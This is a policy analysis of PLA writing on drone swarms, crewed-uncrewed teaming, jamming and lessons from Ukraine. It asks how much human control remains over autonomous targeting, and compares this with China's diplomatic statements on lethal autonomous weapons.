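Three seconds may be enough for a fresh operator with a sharp picture to see that a "tank" is a bus, but it is not enough to consult a map. Group approval gives the operator time to look properly at only a few vehicles. If the software is right about each vehicle 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will misidentify two of the 40 on average, and a group of ten has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. If a group contains one mistake, an operator who checks two vehicles at random has a one in five chance of checking the misidentified one. Sheng, Liang and Song's rule of returning low-confidence cases to a person could improve those odds.

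More time can also solve the problem. If the vehicles are parked and the drones can circle for 20 minutes, one operator can check all 40 vehicles in ten, so group approval is hard to justify against a supply depot.

Civil regulators allow far fewer drones per operator. DroneLife reported in February 2026 that the US Federal Aviation Administration had allowed a security company's remote pilots to oversee up to four automated drones each. The regulator is concerned with safe flight over other people's property, so its figure sets no limit for an army. But even for drones that do not attack anyone, the approved ratio is one twenty-fourth of the one CCTV gives for Atlas.

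### Whether approving an area is still control

Approving a search area is another form of advance authorization, with a precedent in artillery. An officer who orders guns to shell a wood does not see each soldier in it, and a defender of swarms could say that approving a search area is the same decision with a more accurate weapon. In a recent European test that worked roughly this way, a Swedish drone chose and hit a target with the help of a map that a person had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

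The comparison holds for a short attack on a small place. Shells land within a minute or so, while a swarm may search for an hour. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters the area every ten minutes on average, at random. The chance that none enters is 61 per cent during a five-minute attack, but only about one in 400 during an hour-long one. An officer who launches a swarm at noon after seeing an empty road therefore has little say in whether it attacks vehicles that are there at one o'clock, unless the software can tell the vehicles apart or someone keeps watching.

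In area approval a person draws the boundary, but in group approval the software groups the vehicles. If it mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the operator approves an attack on the bus along with the rest of the group. An area approval by an officer who knows the ground can involve more human judgement than a group approval made under pressure, even though the group approval happens closer to the attack.

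The earlier test of whether a rule carries out a person's decision also applies to area approval. A swarm sent over a closed airfield for ten minutes could pass and remain under human control, as long as the officer can cancel the attack. A swarm searching a city for "war potential" could not pass, because too much depends on judgements about particular buildings that nobody has made.

### Stopping a swarm under jamming

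Cancelling an attack after launch requires an abort function, and jamming, which the war in Ukraine has made routine, can block the order. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact continues the attack or breaks off by returning, landing in a safe place or destroying itself.

Wang and Yan clearly favour continuing, and their military argument is strong. If drones break off whenever they lose contact, an enemy can defeat the whole swarm with a jammer. In June, DroneXL (2026) reported on swarm software from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an that is meant to let drones keep hunting when jammed. DroneXL's writer doubted that it would work as described in combat but thought such software would weaken the cheapest defence against drones.

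An abort function has other drawbacks. An enemy who learned to imitate the signal could switch off an attack, though good codes make that difficult. Cheap one-way drones may have nowhere to return to, and 48 of them coming down with live warheads could kill the people the abort was supposed to protect. If crewed aircraft are following the swarm through a gap in the air defences, stopping it could also get the pilots killed.

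One reason to give a swarm an abort function is that the enemy may deceive it. A writer in *PLA Daily* (2021) expected machines to identify targets, plan and strike by themselves, and warned that the enemy would increasingly aim false data at machines as well as people. The writer cited the 1944 Normandy landings, before which the Allies bombed two targets around Calais for every one in Normandy to mislead the Germans about where they would land. A swarm might be deceived in a similar way, and if its drones share reports, one drone's error can spread to the whole group. Somebody watching from outside might notice the error, but would need an abort function to stop the attack. They would also need one to stop the swarm if a ceasefire were declared, since onboard cameras can't detect a ceasefire.

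Jamming also does not block every message equally. Live video may need two million bits a second, whereas a stop order could consist of 100 bits sent over ten seconds. With the same transmitter, each bit of the stop order would have 200,000 times as much energy as a bit of video, so the order might get through much stronger jamming than the video could. A powerful jammer close to the target could still block it. If that jammer reached three kilometres and the drones flew at 50 metres a second, they would be out of contact for the last minute, a much smaller loss of control than an hour's search without contact.

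A reasonable compromise would let drones that lose contact finish attacks only on targets a person had approved within the last few minutes. Jamming could then prevent new attacks but not those under way. Wang and Yan would probably find this too restrictive, since they want the swarm to judge and assign targets by itself when links fail.

The compromise also shows why the CETC engineers should have defined the mission when they boasted that the drones can complete it without a signal. If the mission is to hit one vehicle that an operator has examined, a drone that finishes it after losing contact is much like a missile already in flight. If the mission is to search 48 square kilometres until dark, the drones would go on choosing targets for hours after losing contact with the last person who could object.

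## Crewed and uncrewed platforms fighting together

Manned-unmanned teaming (有人无人协同) covers any crewed and uncrewed platforms that fight as one unit, including helicopters with drones and infantry with robots. The person in charge is usually closer to the targets than the operator of a swarm such as Atlas, who works from a command vehicle. For example, that person may be in a fighter that flies with the drones. A loyal wingman (忠诚僚机) is an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed fighter.

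Teaming differs from remote control in who gives the orders and how much the drone does on its own. A 2024 review of research on such teams, *有人/无人机智能协同* (Lü, Ran, Wang and colleagues), states that operators in ground stations control most drones and that some drones still need two or more operators. A pilot flying another aircraft cannot also do that work, so a drone wingman has to steer itself and accept broad orders such as "search that valley". In a swarm, the drones coordinate with one another and may have no crewed platform nearby. One fighter and one drone are a team but not a swarm, although a fighter could also direct a swarm.

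In a study published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, Chris Bassler and Ben Noon report that by 2021 Chinese theorists expected machines to gradually replace people at the front and saw the most potential for autonomy in the air. Either crewed "mothership" fighters would direct autonomous drones, or masses of drones would overwhelm the enemy. The study does not name the theorists, so it is hard to judge how widely PLA authors shared these expectations. Bassler and Noon also argue that the PLA is aiming for highly centralized decision-making that an enemy could attack through its networks. In a formation led by a mothership, the data link between the fighter and its drones would be an obvious target.

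### What the pilot does and what the drone does

Chinese accounts generally describe drones flying ahead of crewed aircraft. A typical example is the FH-97A, a loyal wingman from Feihong, a subsidiary of the state space company CASC. *“带刀侍卫”来了!* (Fan, Liu and Cao, 2022), a *Global Times* report from that year's Zhuhai air show, describes it scouting ahead of special-mission aircraft so that they can avoid threats. It could also fly close to enemy air defences and jam them so that fighters can get through, or escort crewed aircraft. The report adds that such drones could make up for a limited number of crewed aircraft and an ageing fleet. A drone can also carry extra missiles, serving as what one *PLA Daily* writer calls a "flying magazine" (飞行弹药库).

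Chinese experts have practical reasons to keep a person in the formation. According to CNA's *the race for sixth generation fighter supremacy* (2025), they warn that smoke, terrain and dummy targets can fool a drone's sensors when they would not fool a human eye, and they doubt that Chinese autonomous systems can respond well to unfamiliar situations. The first argument is weaker than it seems, because the pilot may be 100 kilometres behind the drone and would then see only what its sensors send back, as an operator on the ground would.

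Designers also want drone wingmen to do things that a pilot cannot. In *Analysis of Key Capabilities and Technologies for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2024), Zhan, Jia and colleagues, most of them at the National University of Defense Technology, propose that these drones withstand turns of 11 to 15 g, whereas a fighter pilot can tolerate about nine. They also call for an autonomy level "greater than 5", presumably on the American ten-level scale, since Yan and Liu's scale stops at five.

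The fighter designer Wang Haifeng treats autonomy as a trade-off. Wang (2024), in *Development of high performance collaborative combat UAVs*, lists autonomy, cooperation, performance and cost among the design choices that deserve discussion. A drone that relies on the fighter for its decisions can be simpler and cheaper, but it is less useful if it loses its link to the fighter. A drone that decides for itself can keep fighting without the link, but the pilot has to trust its software.

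### From a data feed to a wingman that acts alone

The 2021 *PLA Daily* article *有人/无人机如何协同作战* ("How crewed and uncrewed aircraft fight together") described three forms of cooperation. It criticized the arrangement at the time, in which the two kinds of aircraft could not exchange information directly and one or more levels of headquarters had to coordinate them through the drone's ground station. In the simplest form, the ground station keeps control and the drone sends its pictures straight to the pilot. In the middle form, the ground station flies the drone while the pilot, when authorized, controls its sensors and weapons. In the most advanced form, the pilot commands the whole formation, and the ground station watches and intervenes if necessary. The article expected all three to coexist for a long time.

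*Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides the same progression into five levels, which closely match those in STANAG 4586, a NATO standard it cites.

| What the crewed aircraft can do | *PLA Daily*, 2021 | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange data with the drone through a ground station | Existing practice | Level I |
| Receive the drone's data directly | Simplest form | Level II |
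| Control its payload, such as sensors or weapons | Middle form | Level III |
| Control its flight | Most advanced form | Level IV |
| Control its launch and recovery | Most advanced form, if the fighter releases the drone | Level V |

These steps give the pilot more control over the drone, but Zhang and colleagues expect the drone to become more independent at each level too. By level V it learns by itself and organizes with others. A higher level therefore allows the pilot to command more without specifying which decisions the pilot will make.

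A newer *PLA Daily* scale concentrates on the drone's independence. Zhang Pu and Chai Shuiping (2025), in *协同作战无人机*, borrow the idea of levels from self-driving cars:

- **L1 and L2, following orders.** An L1 drone helps with tasks such as processing information but "cannot do without people" (离不开人). An L2 drone navigates, recognizes targets and can attack by itself, but to some extent still needs clear instructions.
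- **L3 and L4, sharing tasks.** An L3 drone needs almost no dedicated operator. An L4 drone also replans its mission and suggests tactics to the pilot.
- **L5, acting alone.** The drone completes the whole OODA loop without a person and understands strategy as well as tactics. No country has reached this level.

Zhang Pu and Chai illustrate the levels only with foreign drones, so their scale does not show how advanced Chinese drones are. As on the earlier scales, a low level does not guarantee human control. Zhang Pu and Chai put Iran's Shahed attack drones at L1, although a basic Shahed flies to preset coordinates and strikes without further approval.

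They expect future drones to "choose quickly between fighting and not fighting" (快速在战与不战之间做出抉择). In context, this probably means choosing whether to engage in a particular air battle, not whether to start a war. Even so, the 2021 article's middle form would have left that decision to the pilot. The difference between the two articles shows that published ambitions have grown, but it isn't evidence that the air force has changed its rules.

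### The aircraft on show and in service

China's newest teaming aircraft have been shown publicly, but their capabilities are harder to assess. Defense News's *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China’s biennial air show* (2026) describes this month's Zhuhai show as an attempt to impress audiences at home and foreign governments, with exports in mind. Exhibitors therefore have good reason to present planned capabilities as existing ones.

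The J-20S, a two-seat version of the J-20 stealth fighter, is the most likely Chinese "mothership" for drones. It flew over Beijing in the parade of September 2025. According to a commentary on the parade by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the concept is that AI helps the person in the rear seat process information and control several drones in real time. State television had earlier described that person as a "weapons officer", according to South China Morning Post's *Drones to become ‘loyal wingmen’ for China’s advanced J-20 stealth fighter jets*. NIDS concludes that controlling drones from crewed aircraft is becoming a reality. The parade is weak evidence for that, because a flypast doesn't show that a crew can direct a drone in combat.

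The evidence for the GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing attack drone, is stronger. In November 2025 China released the first official footage of it flying with a J-20 and a J-16D, an electronic warfare aircraft, according to The Defense Post's *manned-unmanned aircraft teaming*. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reported that Beijing was promoting the drone's first live-fire strike and its teaming with J-16 and J-20 fighters. The air force evidently flies the GJ-11, but the footage does not show how many it has or whether a fighter pilot ordered the strike.

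Other aircraft are further from proven use. On 1 December state television showed two stealth drones with undisclosed designations at the Zhuhai site, one of them a type from the 2025 parade. *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026) relays public guesses that they are loyal wingmen, scouts or even training targets. The aircraft maker AVIC is showing models of a light fighter, still a concept, with crewed and uncrewed versions. The military commentator Fu Qianshao said in *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026) that he knew of no precedent for building both on one production line. The FH-97A has been on display for four years, but a company's exhibit does not show that the PLA has bought it.

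The crewed aircraft in these teams are much better established than the uncrewed ones. The J-20 and J-16 are in service in large numbers. China Military Online's *PLA Air Force Aircraft for Airshow China 2026 all arrive in Zhuhai* (2026) highlights five aircraft among 33 types of air force equipment, and all five are crewed. FlightGlobal's *Inside the PLA's push for collaborative combat aircraft* argues that the real competition is in software, which visitors cannot inspect at an air show.

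### Robot wolves and who fires

Some of the simplest teams pair helicopters with drones. Zhang and colleagues cite *PLA Daily* reports from 2020 and 2022 on drones that guided helicopter attacks. Usually, the drone finds the target and the helicopter crew fires, so the human role is clear.

That role is less clear with China's armed "robot wolves" (机器狼), four-legged machines about the size of a large dog. *中国“机器狼群”亮相珠海航展* (2026), a post on the portal china.com, describes a pack advancing together at Zhuhai on 2 December. Scouts carry thermal cameras and radar that can detect camouflaged targets several hundred metres away. Others carry rifles, grenade launchers or anti-tank missiles, and support robots carry 20 kilograms of ammunition and have an arm for dealing with explosives. The portal copied the text from a personal account, so the post is a weak source for the machines' performance.

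The writer contrasts the pack with older robots that each needed an operator, and praises the software that lets the wolves share information. When a scout finds a target, the armed wolf "can respond in time" (能够及时响应). This could mean that the wolf fires by itself, or that it moves into position and a soldier with a tablet approves the shot. The post uses "autonomously" (自主) to describe how a support robot handles mines, a much less contentious task. A buyer would need to ask what the armed wolf does without a soldier's input.

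The difference matters most inside buildings. A thermal camera can show a warm body behind a curtain, but not whether the person is a soldier or a resident. Infantry who enter with the robot wolves can shout a warning or look for a weapon. Infantry who wait outside while the wolves go in may see little more than the camera shows.

### Four wingmen and a lost data link

In a hypothetical mission, a J-20S leads four drones against a coastal air-defence radar. One drone scouts, one jams, one imitates a fighter to draw fire, and one carries missiles. After the pilot approves an attack on the radar, the link to all four drones fails.

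The right response differs for each drone. The scout can return to base, since it can no longer send pictures. The jammer should probably continue for a few minutes, because the fighter may be relying on it for protection. The decoy can keep to its planned route. The armed drone is the difficult case. Finishing the attack carries out the pilot's decision if the radar is still where the pilot saw it. But if that radar has switched off and another has appeared five kilometres away, attacking the second one would be the drone's own choice. The second radar might be one of the dummies that Chinese experts warn about, or a civilian radar that guides airliners.

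In the most advanced form the 2021 article describes, the ground station provides a backup. If the pilot's link and the station's link each fail in one mission in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail in only one mission in a hundred. But a single jammer near the target could block both links. Both could then fail in close to one mission in ten, and the backup would be least reliable near the target, where the formation most needs it.

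The pilot may also have to cut the link deliberately. Lü and colleagues note that a crewed aircraft on a stealthy mission must keep radio silence to avoid detection. It could still receive signals from its drones, so the pilot would see the armed drone turn towards the wrong radar but could not stop it without transmitting and risking the fighter. Narrow radio beams reduce this danger, but a pilot who fears for the aircraft will still hesitate to transmit.

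After three minutes without contact, a drone flying at 250 metres a second could be anywhere within 45 kilometres of its last known position. The pilot would have trouble keeping other Chinese aircraft away from it, or telling it from an enemy on radar.

Zhang Pu and Chai want future drones to respond flexibly, "like a person" (像“人”一样), when human control fails. They probably mean that the drones should keep fighting, but the comparison also supports restraint. A human wingman whose radio fails normally follows a procedure agreed before take-off, which may be to rejoin the leader or go home. Even a very good pilot would not usually start looking for new targets alone. A drone that finished only the attack its leader had approved, then flew to an agreed meeting point, would be acting much like a person.

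### A pilot in the formation and control of each shot

The pilot's control over a drone's weapons depends on the order given, not on how near the pilot is. If the pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and orders a drone to fire a missile at it, the pilot controls that shot about as fully as one from the fighter's own weapons bay. The drone needs very little intelligence for this "flying magazine" role. If the order is to suppress all air defences along 50 kilometres of coast, the pilot approves the area and the drone chooses the targets. If the drone automatically shoots down missiles aimed at the fighter, the pilot may learn of the shot only afterwards.

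The pilot of a crewed aircraft may not be in charge of the formation. The Washington Times (2026) reports on an article by the Chinese military author Chai Shan, in which drones support crewed aircraft but groups of intelligentized weapons operate under AI systems for decision-making and management. A US Air Force research institute judged that the article had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", but that is an American assessment, not a PLA order. If such a system assigned targets directly to the drones, the pilot would also receive tasks from the same software.

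A pilot is not necessarily a better judge of whether a drone should fire than an operator on the ground. The pilot may notice that a battle has moved or that friendly aircraft have arrived, and can often send the drone commands with less delay. But a pilot under attack has a strong personal reason to approve a doubtful shot, while an operator in a safe building can consult a map or a lawyer. The second seat of the J-20S helps by letting one person fly while the other supervises the drones, though both could die if the fighter were hit.

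In the armed drone example, an analyst could tell whether a person controlled the shot from a record of which target the pilot had seen, what order the pilot gave, and whether the drone changed targets afterwards. Footage of a fighter and a drone flying in close formation doesn't show any of this.

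## What Chinese military writers take from the drone war in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have used drones in huge numbers since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, and they routinely lose data links, a problem that could also affect a J-20S and its drones. PLA authors study the war because their own forces have no comparable experience. The main *PLA Daily* articles on the subject from 2026 describe foreign armies, and most ran on the newspaper's page for foreign militaries (外军). They contain few recommendations for the PLA, so the lessons for China are mostly inferences from what their authors praise.

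### What Chinese authors observe

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers through goggles showing its camera feed. It usually carries an explosive charge, which the pilot flies into the target. Zhou Lixing, Guo Zhi and Li Bo open their *PLA Daily* article of 8 July 2026, *无人机作战技术加速演进* ("Drone combat technology evolves faster"), with FPV drones hunting heavy armour in Ukraine. They imagine a drone striking an armoured vehicle moments after it appears in a quiet field. They think the fear this spreads has a greater effect than the explosive.

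Wang Dongyang, of the Academy of Military Sciences, gave a more methodical account in the newspaper on 2 November. Ukrainian units send a reconnaissance drone to find the target and an attack drone to follow it. Relay drones extend the range of control, and the crew moves as soon as it launches, before the enemy can strike back. The drone operators also supply target data for follow-up fire and work with artillery.

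*Evolving Forms of War*, an earlier work by Zhao Xiaozhuo, also writing from the Academy, gives software a smaller role. It explains the conflict as mechanized war meeting informatized war, with Ukraine using cheap dual-use technology such as drones and social media to destroy large Russian platforms. In the PLA's scheme, informatized war is the second stage, before intelligentized war. The 2026 articles give much more attention to AI on board the drone. Zhao did not write them, so the difference doesn't prove that the PLA has changed its mind, and the technology at the front has also changed.

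The technology is also cheap. In August, China Aviation News, an industry newspaper, attributed the war's "AI drones" to open-source software and commercial hardware. Its example is an orange cube, sold by CubePilot, that acts as the drone's brain and has a backup processor. Such a cube flies the aircraft, but recognizing a tank takes additional software, and it is unclear from the phrase "AI drone" how much of that software a given drone has.

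### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

Jamming is strongest near the jammer, so a drone tends to lose contact with its pilot just before it hits. It may also lose the signal when it drops behind a hill or a row of houses. Wang Dongyang names two remedies that Ukraine has rushed to the front: fibre-optic control and intelligent guidance for the final approach (末端智能制导).

Wang Dongyang mentions fibre-optic control and last-stretch guidance together, but they have opposite effects on human control. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed, so the pilot can steer until impact. With last-stretch guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works, and software then steers the drone by keeping that shape in the centre of the picture until impact.

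| Control of the drone | Effect of jamming near the target | Who picks the target | Can the pilot call off the attack at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio all the way | The drone misses or crashes | The pilot | Only while the link lasts |
| Fibre-optic cable | None on the link | The pilot | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
| Radio, then software holds a marked target | Little | The pilot | No, once the link fails |
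| Radio, then software searches for a target | Little | The software | No |

Fiber-optic cable weakens the argument that jamming forces armies to take people out of the loop, because it lets a pilot control the drone to the end despite jamming. But the cable adds weight, can snag or snap, and limits the drone's range, and each drone still needs its own pilot. An army that wants range and numbers therefore has reasons other than jamming to prefer autonomous software.

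Last-stretch guidance reduces human control only slightly if the pilot has seen the target. That depends on the distance at which the pilot can recognize the target and the distance at which jamming begins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot can recognize a truck from 800 metres, the drone flies at 25 metres a second, and jamming starts 500 metres from the truck. The pilot then has 12 seconds to mark the truck, and software flies the last 20 seconds. Attacking the truck is a human decision, much like a soldier's choice of target for a guided missile, though the software could still lose the truck behind smoke and lock on to a bus.

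If the jammer reaches three kilometres, the link fails two minutes before impact, 88 seconds before anyone could recognize the truck. Nobody has marked a target for the drone to hold, so it must either turn back or find one itself. A stronger jammer therefore pushes an army from the third row of the table to the fourth, although both might be called "terminal guidance".

In *当无人机拥有“智慧大脑”后* ("When drones have a 'wise brain'"), published on 22 July, Tu Yike, Song Keyang and Yang Zhibo argue that drones that depended on an operator and satellite navigation lost most of their fighting power once they went "offline" or "blind", and that onboard autonomy is the remedy. Their examples are American, Russian, Turkish and Indian, and none comes from the front in Ukraine. One is a "leaderless swarm" design from the American firm L3Harris, whose drones are supposed to carry on after the enemy has destroyed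 their command platform. Another is a reported Russian test in which drones crossed a heavily jammed zone, compared their camera images with a stored terrain map and found a target under camouflage netting.

The Russian system reportedly checks the camera's finding against infrared and radar signatures before attacking. Tu, Song and Yang write that this greatly reduces the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians. It would reduce some errors, since a rock that looks like a tank is unlikely to be warm like one. But the checks help only when the sensors fail for different reasons. A dummy tank with a heater and a metal skin could pass all three, and so could a civilian lorry the size of a military one. The evidence for a large reduction is weak, since it comes from a press report of a test.

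They are more cautious at the end. They consider the reliability and explainability of these systems unsolved, warn that enemies are developing deception and jamming to exploit those weaknesses, and place current technology between an aid to combat and a "limited autonomous combat unit" (有限自主作战单元). Onboard autonomy removes the radio link as a target, but an enemy can attack the software's perception instead.

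### Delta and authority given beforehand

Delta is Ukrainian software that puts reports from drones, sensors and troops on a shared map. Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu, of the Air Force Research Institute, used it to argue for quicker strikes on the foreign-military page of *PLA Daily* on 2 November, in one of the newspaper's recent articles on freedom for frontline commanders. According to DroneXL, which draws on the South China Morning Post, they wrote that "time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower" and that Ukrainian troops may hit a target without asking again if it lies inside the unit's assigned area and a superior has delegated the authority beforehand.

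The Delta rule resembles the advance authorization that other PLA authors want for machines, but in Xu and Feng's account the authority goes to a unit of soldiers, who still look at the target before they attack. The rule removes the call to headquarters, as in the mobile missile launcher case, where only the brigade officer approves the strike. It is therefore not an argument for letting drones choose their own targets.

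Copying Delta's software would also be easier than copying the way it was developed. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* contrasts Delta with the Pentagon's long effort to connect the sensors and commanders of every service. The Pentagon manages that effort from the centre and has made little progress, whereas Delta was built from the bottom up, starting with a single application that worked well. The PLA's approach is closer to the Pentagon's. DroneXL reports that the US Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, told the Senate that the American army cannot match Delta. The American army has far more practice than the PLA in leaving decisions to junior officers.

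### Quantity and the defence against it

Zhou, Guo and Li write that "quantity is quality" (数量即质量) has new life in the age of algorithms. They reason that an air-defence system can deal with several targets or several dozen at once, so hundreds of drones from different directions will fill all its channels, and the attack succeeds if a single drone gets through. Large numbers help even without saturation. If a defence stops each drone with 95 per cent reliability, an attack by 100 drones will get at least one through more than 99 times in 100, and five on average. One drone can be enough against a radar, but not against a dispersed brigade.

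They also describe a dilemma for the defender, who must either fire an expensive missile at a cheap drone or risk losing something important. A single shot is worth firing if it saves a radar that costs more than the missile, however cheap the drone. Their argument is stronger over weeks of attacks, because the defender runs out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones.

Human piloting limits how many drones an army can use. Suppose an army wants to launch 1,000 FPV attacks a day, and each occupies a pilot for 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift. It needs 84 pilots on duty each day, or 17 if software lets each pilot handle five drones at once. A fiber-optic cable can protect a drone's control link from jamming, but it doesn't reduce the number of trained pilots needed. The desire to use more drones may therefore be a more lasting motive for autonomy than the desire for a reliable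 link.

Wang Dongyang reports the most useful evidence on defence, from an exercise called Combined Resolve 26-07. A Ukrainian drone unit called Nemesis played against a US armoured brigade and spotted its heavy vehicles by their dust and heat. Drones caused about 70 per cent of the brigade's losses at first, and under 30 per cent after the Americans changed how they operated. Wang Dongyang takes the exercise as proof of Ukrainian skill, but it is also evidence that a force can adapt to drones fairly quickly. However, the drones' share of losses could also have fallen because other weapons caused more of them.

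A glossary compiled by Xu Fangming and printed with the article defines "low-altitude control" (低空制权) as dominance over uncrewed aircraft in the airspace near the ground. It requires a combination of sensors, jamming, gunfire and decoys, and the contest for it usually comes before the ground attack. The glossary also defines a "drone line" (无人机线), in which networked drones take turns guarding a stretch of front and, on finding a target, either guide fire onto it or attack it directly. This definition leaves out who approves the attack.

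The omission matters less when the target is another drone, because nobody is on board and a mistaken shot destroys only a machine and whatever the debris hits. Counter-drone defence is therefore a comparatively easy case for automatic fire, provided that the system can distinguish a drone from a low-flying helicopter. Automatic fire is as hard a case as any other when the same drone line attacks vehicles and infantry.

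### Whether the pilot is a passing stage

Wang Dongyang presents machine vision on ordinary frontline drones as Ukraine's next goal, which implies that people still pilot most of them. A few operators would then direct many drones alongside ground robots and sensors, and machines would take over the front line from soldiers on watch. Zhou, Guo and Li write that an FPV drone's "eyes" are on a distant operator's head. On larger armed drones, they write, software identifies the target, judges the threat and calculates the shot, and the operator then needs to give only one command. They foresee swarms in which the machines divide the work entirely by themselves.

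Tu, Song and Yang are the most direct, writing that drone warfare's shift from "manual remote control" to "intelligent autonomy" is accelerating. All three articles treat flying drones by hand as a stage that armies will leave behind.

The articles differ on human approval of attacks. Tu, Song and Yang insist that an algorithm is only a tool and cannot replace people in making the final decision (最终决断), but earlier in the same article they describe a drone that lies in wait behind enemy lines and attacks a valuable target without waiting for orders. As with the "final control" of Sheng, Liang and Song, these statements are consistent only if the final decision is the decision to send the drone. Zhou, Guo and Li include a human command when they describe present-day operations but mention none in their account of swarms. Wang Dongyang doesn't discuss approval.

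None of them considers that flying drones may be harder to automate than the forecasts assume. After nearly five years of fighting, people still fly most of the drones, despite jamming, heavy losses and strong incentives to automate. Ukraine's plans to equip most drones with machine vision support the Chinese view, and so does the pace of change. Wang Dongyang counts 413 drone systems that Ukraine's defence ministry newly registered in the first half of 2026. But Ukraine has not yet carried out those plans across the front.

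### How well outsiders think China is learning

Foreign observers disagree about how much China has gained from studying the war. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls Beijing's effort the most systematic of any outside power, but limited because China is not fighting in the war. Morris and colleagues at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis were less impressed in June 2025. They found that PLA-affiliated analysts were studying Ukraine, the Caucasus and Gaza closely, and had drawn lessons about strikes guided by live reconnaissance, loitering munitions, saturation by swarms, and decoys that wear down air defences. But they judged the PLA's use of drones largely tactical, with little published thought on how drones would shape a campaign or deter an enemy.

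They rely on a small sample, a month of Chinese sources centred on one *PLA Daily* article, and don't state how many studies of Ukraine they read. They also cite the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which barely mentions drones, but a textbook from 2020 cannot show what the PLA failed to learn from an invasion in 2022. Still, the glossary of November 2026 supports their judgement. Its "death zone" (死亡地带), the strip where drones keep up constant fire, reaches a dozen or so kilometres beyond the defensive line, which is a tactical distance. The two judgements are compatible if China collects lessons systematically but has not yet built a theory from them.

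The PLA may also fail to act on the lessons it collects. Jones and colleagues still expect it to have trouble with dynamic targeting, the task at which Delta excels.

### From a static front to the Taiwan Strait

The drone war in Ukraine took its present form because the front stopped moving. *Future Air Battles Envisioned by China*, Aita's chapter for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, starts from Russia's failure to win control of the air, after which the conflict became a war of attrition. If the PLA won the air battle over Taiwan in the first days, it might never need to fight as Ukraine does. If it did not, the lessons from Ukraine would become relevant, but they would need considerable adaptation.

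The most obvious difference is distance. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, roughly ten times the depth of the death zone defined in the glossary, so small FPV drones could not cross it. The PLA would have to carry them on ships or aircraft, while the defenders could launch theirs from garages near the beach. A landing craft at 15 knots would need a little over half an hour to cover the last 15 kilometres, without cover. For the first hours at least, cheap drones would favour Taiwan. Two Taiwanese air force officers, 鍾蕎安 and 羅德駿, draw much the same lessons from Ukraine as PLA writers do. They recommend autonomous flight, target recognition, electronic warfare and decisions by frontline commanders, and add that drone factories need as much protection as command centres. *Unmanned Systems in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Hrechko 2026), a master's thesis at Taiwan's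 National Chengchi University, treats it as an open question whether Ukrainian tactics would work at sea, even for the defender.

Software would detect targets more easily at sea, where a ship stands out against the water better than a truck does against a hedge. Identifying whose ship it is would be harder among fishing boats, ferries and foreign coast guard vessels. A mistake could bring another country into the war, whereas in Ukraine the main belligerents have long been fixed.

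Delta's area rule may be the hardest of all to apply to a landing. Where the front has barely moved for months, almost every vehicle in a strip beyond it belongs to the enemy and most civilians have left, so a commander can assign the strip to a unit with some confidence. In a landing, friendly and hostile troops are mixed together on a populated coast, and any boundary may be wrong within hours. The rule would work better later, if the landing stalled and a line formed around the beachhead.

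The PLA is already training its own troops for part of this problem. On 10 November *PLA Daily* described a night exercise in which an airborne company commander named Xue parachuted in with an assault group and learned on landing that enemy drones were over the drop zone. Xue had to decide how to respond, and staying hidden was vital to the mission. The article is titled "There are no fixed answers in war" (打仗没有固定答案). That idea is hard to reconcile with rules written before take-off, because wind may scatter a company outside the area its orders assigned.

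## China's diplomatic commitments on human control compared with its military writing

China's diplomats have proposed banning one kind of autonomous weapon, which no PLA author seems to want. They have also said that people should be able to halt every other autonomous weapon at any time, a condition that several ideas in the PLA's newspaper would not meet. Whether the military writing conflicts with the diplomacy therefore depends on which of these two positions it is compared with.

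The diplomatic papers also carry more authority than the military writing. They state the government's position, mainly to foreigners, while the military ideas come mostly from signed *PLA Daily* articles that express personal views. A conflict between the two would therefore not show that the PLA had broken a promise.

### What China has put on record

Most of the papers come from meetings under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In December 2016 China told the convention's review conference that it supported a legally binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons, according to *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), a machine-written summary in the AGORA policy database.

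China's position was less clear in April 2018. A new position paper defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features but did not call for a treaty, and Kania noted on Lawfare that it asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants such weapons outlawed, asked what the ban would cover. The delegation replied that it supported a ban on use but not on development or production, which would leave the PLA free to design and stockpile the weapons.

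In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on regulating military AI. The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called it "gibberish" because it did not restrict machines that choose and fire on their own targets. The criticism is fair as to the paper's legal effect, although few military powers' policies would meet the same standard. China made its fullest statement the next year in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones.

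In Lima in November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, issued a statement confirming that they "should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, in the Chinese wording that CCTV News repeated this October). They also promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the warning system that informs it, so a leader could still order a launch because software had falsely detected incoming missiles.

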